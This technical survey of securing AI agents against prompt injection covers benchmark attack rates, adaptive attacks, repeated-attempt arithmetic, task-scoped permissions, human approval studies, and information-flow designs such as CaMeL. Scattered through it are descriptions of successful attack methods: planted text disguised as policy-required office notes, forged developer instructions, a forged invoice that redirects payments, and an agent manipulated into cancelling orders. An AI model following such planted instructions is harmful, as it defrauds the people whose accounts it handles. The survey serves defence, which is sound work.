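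The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. With Opus 4.8 controlling a browser, the success rate was 31.5% without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5% with them, VentureBeat reports. For Opus 5, the browser rate was zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Yet Opus 5 scored 10.0% on FrontierBreach. The browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, and a company that builds an agent on the same model may not get the same protection. Even for browsing, the true rate may not be zero. If it were 2.3%, 129 independent runs would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

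VentureBeat credits ART, one of the benchmarks Anthropic uses, to the testing company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute. ART grew out of a public contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that contestants made 1.8 million attacks on agents running 22 models and that over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. The organisers then built the benchmark from the contest's data, and its success rate was close to 100% on every agent they tested. The models were of the same generation, but the contest rate counts every attempt, while the benchmark uses only attacks selected for being effective.

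Gray Swan later ran a contest on indirect injection alone, with a stricter definition of success. The agent had to carry out the harmful action and also hide it, so that an employee checking its replies would notice nothing wrong. Gray Swan counted 8,648 successes in more than 272,000 attempts, again about 3%.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Real attackers can change their text when it fails. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapt in this way to test 12 defences, some against injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model. In one method, a program proposes a planted text, observes the agent's response, and alters the more promising versions again. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 human participants.

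Four of the defences were filters, separate models that try to recognise an attack before it does any harm. The automated search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like office notes and presented the attacker's goal as a routine step that company policy required before the user's task could go ahead. A filter strict enough to catch such notes would also block a lot of genuine mail.

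Training models to resist planted instructions did no better. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%, and another trained model failed in every case the researchers tried. The attacks often worked by imitating the developer's standing instructions, because models don't reliably distinguish instructions from data. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

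These attackers had plenty of computing power and could see a filter's confidence scores while attacking it, advantages that a thief might lack. Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. They still recommend filters as one layer, because filters are cheap to run and stop unsophisticated attacks. That fits Unit 42's good result with Amazon's filter.

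*Adaptive Adversaries* measured the effect of persistence more directly. In its 21 scenarios, an attacking model succeeded 0–1% of the time with its first message, but 8.3–19.0% of the time when it could read the defender's replies and change tactics over 15 rounds. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds, much like an agent that handles each incoming email separately.

Training has improved since 2025. Nasr and colleagues had argued that training against a fixed list of attacks doesn't generalise, and that the attacks have to develop during training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training of this kind on a large scale. The attacking model, GPT-Red, earns a reward when it makes a defending model fail, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still finish their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find different attacks.

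On a copy of a public injection contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's tests, forged reasoning, which Ye and colleagues studied, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability.

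So training can make a large difference, though FrontierBreach still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol a third of the time. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A collection of thousands of attacks may repeat the same one many times, so its size is a poor guide to what a model trained on it has learned to resist.

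### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4%, that chance passes 50% after 29 attempts and reaches about 91% after 100. At the 0.21% that OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra, it would be about 19% after 100 attempts.

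Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* shows how much this matters, giving success rates for strong attacks on that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

| Attempts | Chance of a success if attempts were independent | Measured by Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate keeps rising with repeated attempts, but much more slowly than the formula predicts. Some situations are easy to attack and others very hard, so once attacks have succeeded in the easy ones, further attempts are mostly against the hard ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's result could reflect the same pattern. If 2.4% means 5 successes in 210 runs, they could all have come from one case that worked all five times, or from five cases that worked once each. If one case produced all five, repeating an attack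 would rarely be necessary with the right text and wouldn't help with the wrong text.

Willison (2026) reports a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded. If each email had independently had even a 0.1% chance of working, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. The agent had explicit rules against revealing secrets or obeying commands in email, and it had one obvious thing to protect. An agent that has to act on its mail all day is harder to defend. The volume of messages also led Google to suspend an account, so attacks repeated at this scale are conspicuous.

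Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. As the 15-round test suggests, an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than one who blindly repeats the same attempt. An attacker can also practise elsewhere, so the company that owns the target may see only the final, successful attempt. OpenAI let GPT-Red rehearse on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in its office before attacking the real one. GPT-Red got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

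An attack that works on one model often works on others. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of attacks transfer between models. The share could be higher among one company's agents, because many of them may run on the same model.

### Designing for a known failure rate

Even with the best of these results, a zero-trust designer has to plan for a hijacked agent. The loss depends on the attack success rate, how many hostile texts reach the agent, and how much damage one success can do. No benchmark measures how many hostile texts reach the agent, and the damage depends on the agent's permissions.

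The choice of model is still a serious security decision. Grok 4.5 obeyed planted instructions about 38 times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon in the same test, and few settings an administrator can change are likely to make that much difference. A better model makes successful attacks rarer, but each one costs just as much if the agent can send any amount to any account. Falling for one skilled attack in forty might be tolerable for an agent that sorts support tickets, but it isn't for one that pays suppliers.

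Shared weaknesses also make it less effective to have a second agent approve the first one's actions. If each agent independently fell for 7.6% of attacks, both would fail about 0.6% of the time. If they run on the same model and read the same invoice, both could fail close to 7.6% of the time. A second check adds more protection when it fails for different reasons than the first, as a fixed payment limit or a phone call to the supplier does.

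A company should also repeat its tests whenever the vendor changes the model, since Kimi's newer version did worse than its older one. A good test result is a weak reason to grant an agent wider permissions, because the next attacker may use text that nobody has tested. Designs that stay secure even when the model is fooled, or monitors that catch it in time, would be better reasons.

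## Experiments that narrow an agent's permissions

An agent can only do what its permissions allow, even if an attacker persuades it to attempt more. Several researchers have narrowed agents' permissions and measured either how much access this removed or how many attacks still worked.

Most companies start with a fixed role, which gives the procurement agent every permission the accounts department might need, whatever task it is working on. A company can instead grant permissions for one task at a time. When the agent starts on an invoice, it gets access to that invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's record, and loses it when it finishes. A narrower system also checks the values in each tool call, so the agent can pay this supplier only up to the amount on the purchase order. For the riskiest calls, such as a change of bank account, the system can pause until a person approves.

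In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argues that companies settled for role-based access because changing an employee's access for every task took too much staff time. An agent's task arrives as text, and software can turn that text into a list of permissions in milliseconds.

Permissions for one task work best when the credential expires with the task. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that starts a separate copy of an agent for each conversation and gives it its own digital certificate. When the copy has been idle for five minutes, the platform shuts it down and deletes its network identity. The platform puts passwords and keys only in the compartments that need them, usually those that run connectors, and never in the one that runs the model. Keeping credentials away from the model would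 have made AgentCorruption harder, because the chatbot in that attack could read its own credentials and send them out.

A thief who steals such a certificate has minutes to use it, whereas Drift's tokens worked from 8 to 20 August. But a hijacked agent is still running, so its certificate is still valid. Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company behind Agyn, report no attack tests. Their table compares Agyn with four rivals on seven features, and only Agyn has all seven.

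### Noyan's count of unneeded permissions

Noyan used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, out of 15 that an agent might hold, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The four most dangerous permissions counted for three points each, the next eight for two and the last three for one, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points of exposure.

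The main defence was a classifier, a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The second defence was a fixed limit for each department.

| Method | Points removed | Points left | Share removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 0 | 31 | 0% | 0% |
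| Department limits | 8.65 | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 26.15 | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier accounted for nearly all the permissions removed. Adding the department limits removed one more permission from each of two tasks, and both tasks needed the permission they lost. The score still rose because it counts every removal, even of a needed permission, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

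Of the 4.85 points that remain, an average of only 0.53 per task came from permissions the task didn't need. The other 4.3 or so came from permissions it did need, which no classifier could remove without breaking the task. So there is little left to cut at this level of detail. Noyan reaches a similar view and suggests splitting the permissions themselves. "Read the database", for instance, covers both a list of public holidays and everyone's salary, and it accounted for about a third of the excess points.

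Narrowing permissions often removed ones that tasks needed. Before running the tests, Noyan set two conditions for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a permission they needed, and precision should be at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 types. No version met both conditions. The main classifier had a precision of 0.915, but 21% of tasks lost a needed permission. With 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, only 11% of tasks lost a needed permission, but precision was 0.842. The main classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so it might do worse at a new company.

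In practice, about one task in five would either fail or stop to ask somebody for more access. Stopping to ask is also a problem, because it turns a permissions system into an approval system, and people don't review approval requests very well.

A third defence banned dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading the database and sending web requests in the same task. It added nothing on top of the classifier. Without the classifier, the bans cut exposure in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, and blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the banned pair, but the department's role held both, so the rule removed one. Noyan thinks the ban should apply only once an agent has used the first permission and tries to use the second. That seems right, though nobody has tested it on this data.

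None of the 600 tasks contained an attack, so removing 84.4% of the points doesn't show what share of attacks would be stopped. An attacker usually needs one or two useful permissions, and whether those are removed depends on the task. If the procurement agent's task is to update bank details, the classifier will grant the permission the attacker wants.

The classifier offers some protection against planted text because it reads the task description before the agent opens any documents, so an instruction hidden in an invoice arrives too late to widen the agent's permissions. This protection depends on who writes the description. If an incoming email starts the agent, the email may become all or part of the description, and Noyan concedes that the classifier will grant whatever a poisoned description calls for. The department limits would still hold, but they leave 22 of the 31 points.

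### Narrow tokens against live injections

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested attacks in an experiment designed to separate whether the model generates a request for a harmful action from whether the system carries it out. An attack success rate usually combines the two.

The test had 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. An agent read planted text and then chose a tool call. Hagverdiyev recorded the call and sent it unchanged to the same service under several kinds of credential. Because the call was fixed, any difference in attack rate came from the access check rather than from chance differences in the model's choices.

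With a broad token, which proved the agent's identity but didn't limit its actions, the service carried out harmful actions in 8.9% to 37.8% of attacked runs, depending on the model. With a narrow token, which listed the actions and resources the task needed, it carried out none. The models were just as susceptible to the attacks with the narrow token. They attempted 2,054 actions outside their tasks, of which the broad token let 1,649 through and the rest failed for other reasons. The narrow token blocked no request that the task permitted, and the check added no noticeable delay to a response that took about two milliseconds.

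Two more versions of the narrow token did no better because the first had left no room for improvement. One used DPoP, which protects against stolen tokens but not hijacked agents.

Hagverdiyev wrote the list of permitted actions for each scenario and defined an attack as a call outside that list, so a working check was bound to stop every attack and produce a result of zero. Hagverdiyev acknowledges this. The experiment does show that models often make such calls, and that a simple, fast check catches them when given the right list. It doesn't show that a company can write that list, or that agents finish their work correctly afterwards. The models were also small and much weaker than those companies now rent.

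Calls on the list can still be harmful. In an earlier trial, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice. The token allowed both payments because it specified the action and the account but could not limit the agent to one payment.

### Systems that write the rules themselves

No administrator has time to write a list for every task by hand. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write it. Progent sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any call that doesn't match a rule. A rule can restrict the values in a call as well as the tool, for example by allowing Slack messages only to Alice.

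In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. At first, Progent only lets the agent search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack. The agent now needs permission to read mail and post messages, so the language model proposes wider rules. But one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model might propose a rule allowing that too.

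Progent uses a separate program, not the language model, to check each proposed change to the agent's rules. The program works out by logic whether the change would let the agent do anything it couldn't do before. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect at once. Any change that widens them needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the company has chosen. Even if planted text completely fools the language model, it can't add a permission without that approval.

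On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. AgentDojo's attacks are old, and newer ones are much better at fooling models. This matters less for Progent than for a model trained to resist injection, because a fixed rule blocks a forbidden call no matter how the attacker worded the email.

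*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested Progent, using hand-written rules, alongside the paper's own system, and no attacks succeeded against either. Under attack, agents protected by Progent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks, slightly more than agents protected by the paper's system. This is decent evidence because the developers of a rival system have little reason to favour Progent. However, agents fail some tasks without any defence, and these figures don't separate those failures from the ones Progent caused.

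Only 6% of rule changes in the AgentDojo test needed approval, which is a light load for the approver. But those are the hard cases, where a request for something new could come from a legitimate to-do list or an attacker's email.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, which limits an agent's permissions to exact values. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their balance at Citi from their account at Chase. Ordinary OAuth can only give the agent permission to make transfers. Under PAuth, Chase also receives the user's request and independently works out that it should expect one transfer to Citi for a quarter of the balance Citi reports. Citi signs the balance so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase will accept a transfer of $100 but not $101.

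Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 bad calls, which had changed amounts, swapped tools or skipped conditions. PAuth allowed every task and blocked every bad call. The researchers wrote the bad calls themselves instead of collecting them from a hijacked agent, which is reasonable for testing a check that doesn't depend on why the agent made a call.

When PAuth stops an unexpected call, it asks the user, who can still approve it. Hagverdiyev also points out that the perfect score on legitimate tasks came after the researchers had reworded them. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 went through without a question to the user. PAuth assumes that users give precise instructions, but people give vague ones. It also assumes that users review each task carefully before submitting it, and that every service runs a language model able to interpret the task.

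The procurement agent shows another limit. Citi's signature shows that the balance came from Citi, which is the authority on it. A mail server could also validly sign the account number in a forged invoice, but it is not the authority on that number. If the task is "pay this invoice to the account printed on it", an agent that pays the forged account is following the task.

The table sets out the three systems and a fourth, aiAuthZ, a gateway with a fixed list of approved payees.

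| System | Attacks without it | Attacks with it | Legitimate work | Source of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagverdiyev's narrow tokens | 8.9% to 37.8% succeeded | None succeeded | No permitted request refused | The researcher |
| Shi and colleagues' Progent, on AgentDojo | 39.9% succeeded | 1.0% succeeded | 6% of rule changes needed approval | A language model, plus an approver |
| Sharma and colleagues' PAuth | 634 bad calls, written by the researchers | All went to the user | 71 of 100 tasks ran without a question, or all 100 after rewording | The user's own words |
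| *aiAuthZ* (2026) | None of 20 succeeded | None of 20 succeeded | Completed tasks fell from 100% to 80% | A fixed list |

In the aiAuthZ test, both 2026 models already resisted AgentDojo's standard attack, so the gateway had no successful attacks to prevent. It still blocked seven calls that served the attacker, so the models weren't entirely immune. It also blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee, the same problem as with a supplier who really has changed banks. That one refusal caused the whole drop to 80%, so the test must have contained very few different tasks, and the percentage shouldn't be taken as typical.

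A related system, PCAS, checks each action against a policy that somebody has to write in a formal language. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. This measures whether agents follow the policy, which is different from an attack success rate.

### How much of this is zero trust

The narrow tokens are an application of zero trust. Rose and colleagues called for least privilege on each request, with the decision made outside the program that makes the request, and Hagverdiyev tested exactly that. The approved list in aiAuthZ is also ordinary zero trust, and its drawback is a usual one for that approach.

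Both Progent and Noyan's classifier enforce their limits in the same way, but they add a language model that writes the limits. The 2020 standard leaves that to people, who can't write new limits for each email an agent opens. I'd call both systems zero trust with a language model added, and Noyan's errors came from that model.

PAuth is further from the standard. It takes its limits from what the user asked for and keeps a signed record of where each value came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes established policy engines as deciding mostly on identity, group membership and the attributes of the resource. If PAuth stops an attack that those engines would have allowed, the success is due to the new control.

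Better ways to determine which permissions a task needs could reasonably count as improvements to zero trust. But a company that installed a zero-trust product in 2024 almost certainly doesn't have any of them, so it can't claim their results.

### Language models as the policy engine

*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) keeps the structure of zero trust but uses a group of agents to decide on access requests. A lead agent receives each request and consults agents that specialise in matters such as identity, certificates, threats and device health. If any of the identity, certificate or threat agents rejects the request, it fails. Otherwise, the agents score the request, and the lead agent compares a weighted average of the scores with a threshold.

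The researchers tested this on 160 invented requests in a simulated military network, half of which the system should have refused. It got 95% right, wrongly allowing three requests and wrongly refusing five. They also wrote the same policies as plain if-then rules, which got all 160 right.

The rules took 0.7 milliseconds for one request. The language models took about 46 seconds when the first group of agents decided the request alone, and 134 seconds when it needed both groups, as every approved request did. An office agent that made ten approved tool calls would wait 22 minutes for permission. The test computer had no graphics processor, so better hardware would make the models much faster, but even if the shorter time fell a thousandfold, they would still be some 65 times slower than the rules.

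The rules' perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers built the requests from conditions the rules covered. Roy and colleagues argue that language models will handle new kinds of attack better and can adopt a changed policy without anyone rewriting code. They demonstrated the policy change in one case, but they didn't test any new kinds of attack.

The study also didn't test prompt injection, which is a more serious gap. Its agents read details of the request as part of their prompts, so a system meant to contain agents that can be fooled would itself depend on such agents. The design limits this risk somewhat, because one fooled agent can refuse access but can't grant it alone. However, all the agents run on the same model, so text that fools one may well fool the others. On the evidence so far, companies should use language models to help write access rules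 and leave the decisions to ordinary code.

### Checking what an agent did against its task

Li and colleagues designed the AEGIS system to catch agents that have already started to misbehave on a research supercomputer. AEGIS gives each agent a profile of what its task allows, including the files it may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and how much data it may send. A probe in the operating system tracks what the agent does and, once a second, sends a signed record to a central program, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious the breach is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its files, pause it or shut it down. Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on a single machine of the kind used in supercomputers, and ran further tests in simulation.

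The researchers tested AEGIS against four attacks: instructions hidden in shared data, instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three attempts, after about half a second, and raised no false alarms during 42 legitimate actions.

The half-second detection time mostly reflects the set-up, because the attacks began in the middle of each one-second interval and were detected at the end. When the researchers lengthened the interval to ten seconds, detection took five. Before detection, between 50 and 519 bytes got out, which is a trivial amount of a genomics dataset but enough to hold a password. Half a second is also long enough for the procurement agent to change a bank account, although somebody could change it back before the next payment.

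AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions, which is encouraging but limited evidence. If it wrongly flagged 7% of legitimate actions, it would still get through 42 of them without a false alarm about one time in twenty. The same team also built the attacks, the profiles and the simpler defences it used for comparison. The best of those defences caught two of the four attacks.

Much of AEGIS is zero trust applied more thoroughly than usual. Its profile follows least privilege by giving an agent only the permissions one task needs, and the zero trust standard already called for checks that continue during access. AEGIS adds a comparison across agents, which caught the smuggling. Each of the two agents looked harmless alone because one only wrote a file and the other only read it.

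A company that rents its software would struggle to use AEGIS, which needs a probe in the operating system and control over the program that starts and stops jobs. A university has that access on its own supercomputer, but a Salesforce customer doesn't have it on Salesforce's machines. Li and colleagues also say that the protection is only as good as the profile. If the profile permits edits to bank details, AEGIS won't report them.

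### How carefully people review requests

PAuth sends unexpected calls to the user. Progent can refer requests for wider access to a person, as can Noyan's classifier. Human approval is therefore part of the defence, and there is now some measured evidence of how well that approval works.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

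The volunteers fell into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different amount of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those values, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
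| The same facts, with a statement of the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw an ordinary prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. People given better information approved considerably fewer, but even those who saw the best screen approved almost a quarter. Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. The last drop, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be chance because the groups were so small.

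The volunteers were unpaid and had no money at stake, so an accountant might be more careful with real payments. But results at work are more likely to be worse, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe and the volunteers saw only a dozen. An employee might approve hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one arrives, and may have stopped reading by then. Hossain and colleagues make the same point and suggest testing with rarer attacks.

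Evidence from people who use agents supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request. For example, a request to run a script may show only the script's name. These reports can't show how often approval works, because nobody files a report when it does.

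Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore count approvals given out of tiredness as evidence of trust, and prompt users even less often.

When PAuth sends a bad call to the user, or Progent sends an approver a rule that widens the agent's permissions, that person may still approve the attack. Progent reduces this risk by making few requests, and PAuth does so by showing the exact values. The risk would be greater with Noyan's classifier, which would interrupt one task in five, nearly always over a legitimate request, and so train people to approve.

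Hossain and colleagues also let their monitoring software block actions without asking anyone. With one small model, the number of attacked runs that ended in an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate runs fell only from 104 to 100. The volunteers saw different cases, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests using software wherever a rule is enough and asking people only about the few remaining requests.

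A refusal also has to limit what the agent does next. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* denied several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

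## Experiments that keep untrusted text from steering actions

When a task needs the same permission that an attacker wants, information-flow control adds another check. It examines where the values in a tool call came from and whether an outsider's text influenced the decision to make the call. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s to keep secrets from leaking between programs. Information-flow control supplies what Surapani and colleagues called the provenance graph.

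### Labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes software that labels the data a tool returns according to its source. One part of the label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it. For example, an emailed invoice is untrusted, while a purchase order from the company's own database is trusted. The other part lists the people who may read the data.

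The software then carries the labels through every operation. A result computed from two inputs gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the mildest label at least as strict as both:

label(result) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2)

Combining trusted and untrusted data produces untrusted data. Only people allowed to read both sources may read the result. For example, if Ana and Ben may read a contract, and Ben and Carla may read a note, only Ben may read a summary of the two.

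Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if both the decision to take it and the values in it are trusted. The second allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. Neither policy depends on recognising hostile text, so better wording doesn't help the attacker.

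Language models make the middle step difficult. In an ordinary program, it is possible to track which inputs produced each output. A model mixes everything in its context, so it is safest to assume that all of its output depends on all of its input. Once an agent has read one untrusted email, every later action counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The policies stopped every attack, but they also cut the share of tasks an ordinary agent completed from 84% to 42%, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings.

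### How CaMeL works

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models to keep untrusted text away from the one that makes the decisions. A privileged model takes the user's request and directs the tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Its answers go into named slots, which the privileged model can pass along without reading their contents.

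Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found a flaw in this design. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and instructions hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though the plan hasn't changed.

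Their own system, CaMeL, closes the hole by adding labels:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. Neither model can call a tool directly.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
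4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and gives any value computed from it the same restrictions. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though they are not the kind that Hardy recommended.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the labels and allows or refuses the call. The system can also ask the user.

In Bob's case, the interpreter has tracked that the address came from the notes. If the user already trusts that address, the document is sent. Otherwise, the user has to approve sending it.

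### The procurement invoice in CaMeL

Suppose a clerk asks the procurement agent to process the day's invoices. The privileged model writes a program without seeing them. The program has the quarantined model extract each invoice's order number, amount and due date, then fetches the purchase order and the supplier's record. If the invoice amount doesn't exceed the order amount, the program schedules a payment to the account on record.

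The hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account reaches only the quarantined model. The program has no line that edits a supplier record, and nothing in an invoice can add such a line, so the attack fails even if the quarantined model follows the instruction.

A fooled model can still return false values, such as a higher amount or another supplier's order number, so the policy matters too. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule that blocks a payment if untrusted data influenced either the recipient or the amount. That would stop every payment here, so the company would need a looser rule that accepts amounts up to the value of the order but takes account numbers only from the company's own records. The attacker might then get a real supplier paid too much or too early, but couldn't redirect the money.

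Now suppose the supplier has emailed a notice of new bank details, and the clerk asks the agent to update the record from it. This task requires copying a value from an untrusted document. The program is correct, and the label correctly marks the number as coming from an email, but a forged notice would produce the same program and label. The policy has to allow both updates or refuse both, so someone still has to phone the supplier to confirm the details.

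The label makes that person's job easier because the approval screen can show which value needs checking and which document it came from. But Hossain and colleagues found that even well-informed reviewers make mistakes.

AgentDojo contains a very similar task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a user asking an agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, which also gives the account to pay. The benchmark counts payment as success. Many accounts departments would rather the agent stopped and asked, so a company might prefer that an agent not complete some of the tasks these tests count as lost.

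### Completed tasks, stopped attacks and computing costs

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, CaMeL completed 53.6% of legitimate tasks when not under attack, and no attacks against it succeeded. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compare these published figures with their own test of an undefended agent on the same model. That agent completed 83.0% of tasks, and 57.7% of attacks against it succeeded. During attacks, the two completed similar shares of legitimate tasks, 54.5% with CaMeL and 50.0% without. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable", which seems to overstate how well it performs when not under attack.

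Other reports of how many AgentDojo tasks CaMeL completes vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites 67%, and *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) reports 59.8%. But *AgentSys* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) both report about 30%, with no successful attacks against CaMeL. *AgentSys* used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, which explains part of the gap. Both low figures also come from developers who were comparing CaMeL with their own system and had little reason to optimize CaMeL's performance. The SecureClaw system completed 59 of 97 tasks, compared with CaMeL's 29, and let through 4 of 629 attacks.

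CaMeL needs careful setup because the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add an exact description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL could do reasonably well.

Nikolaou and colleagues distinguished tasks that CaMeL failed because of a bad plan from tasks that its policies blocked. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks. In 22 others, the program the model wrote didn't do what the user wanted. CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 of the remaining 26, and probably most of the other nine. Better models should write better programs, but they won't change a policy that refuses untrusted values.

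CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. For the median AgentDojo task, Bhagwatkar and colleagues report 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens. Their averages work out at about 3.6 and 6.1 times, so a minority of tasks must use far more tokens than the rest. *AgentSys* reports a total of 6.09 million tokens for CaMeL, against 0.82 million without a defence.

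Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to defend, because the plan has to cover every screen that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the defense raised output from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000 over 17 tasks, though the defended agent had up to five attempts at each task.

An accounts department could easily accept this, because even seven times the tokens would cost little compared with one stolen supplier payment, and an invoice can wait a minute. Delay matters more when a customer is waiting in a chat window. Tallam and Miller, who work at the security firm SentinelAI, estimate that having the quarantined model read ten emails can take over ten seconds. They say that reusing stored plans and extracting data from structured files with ordinary code cut tokens and delay by up to half in internal tests.

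### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, keeps the usual cycle in which the model receives each result before choosing its next step. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the label of the model's context. Trusted data enters the context as usual, but untrusted data is stored in a variable, and the model is given only the variable's name. The model can therefore respond to trusted results as they arrive, whereas CaMeL's planner must commit to a plan beforehand.

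Sometimes the next step depends on what the hidden text contains. A user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if it finds one. FIDES can restrict a quarantined model to answering yes or no. The answer may be wrong, but one word can't contain an instruction, so a company might let it influence the plan. FIDES records the type of answer in the label, and the policy can treat a yes or no more leniently than free text.

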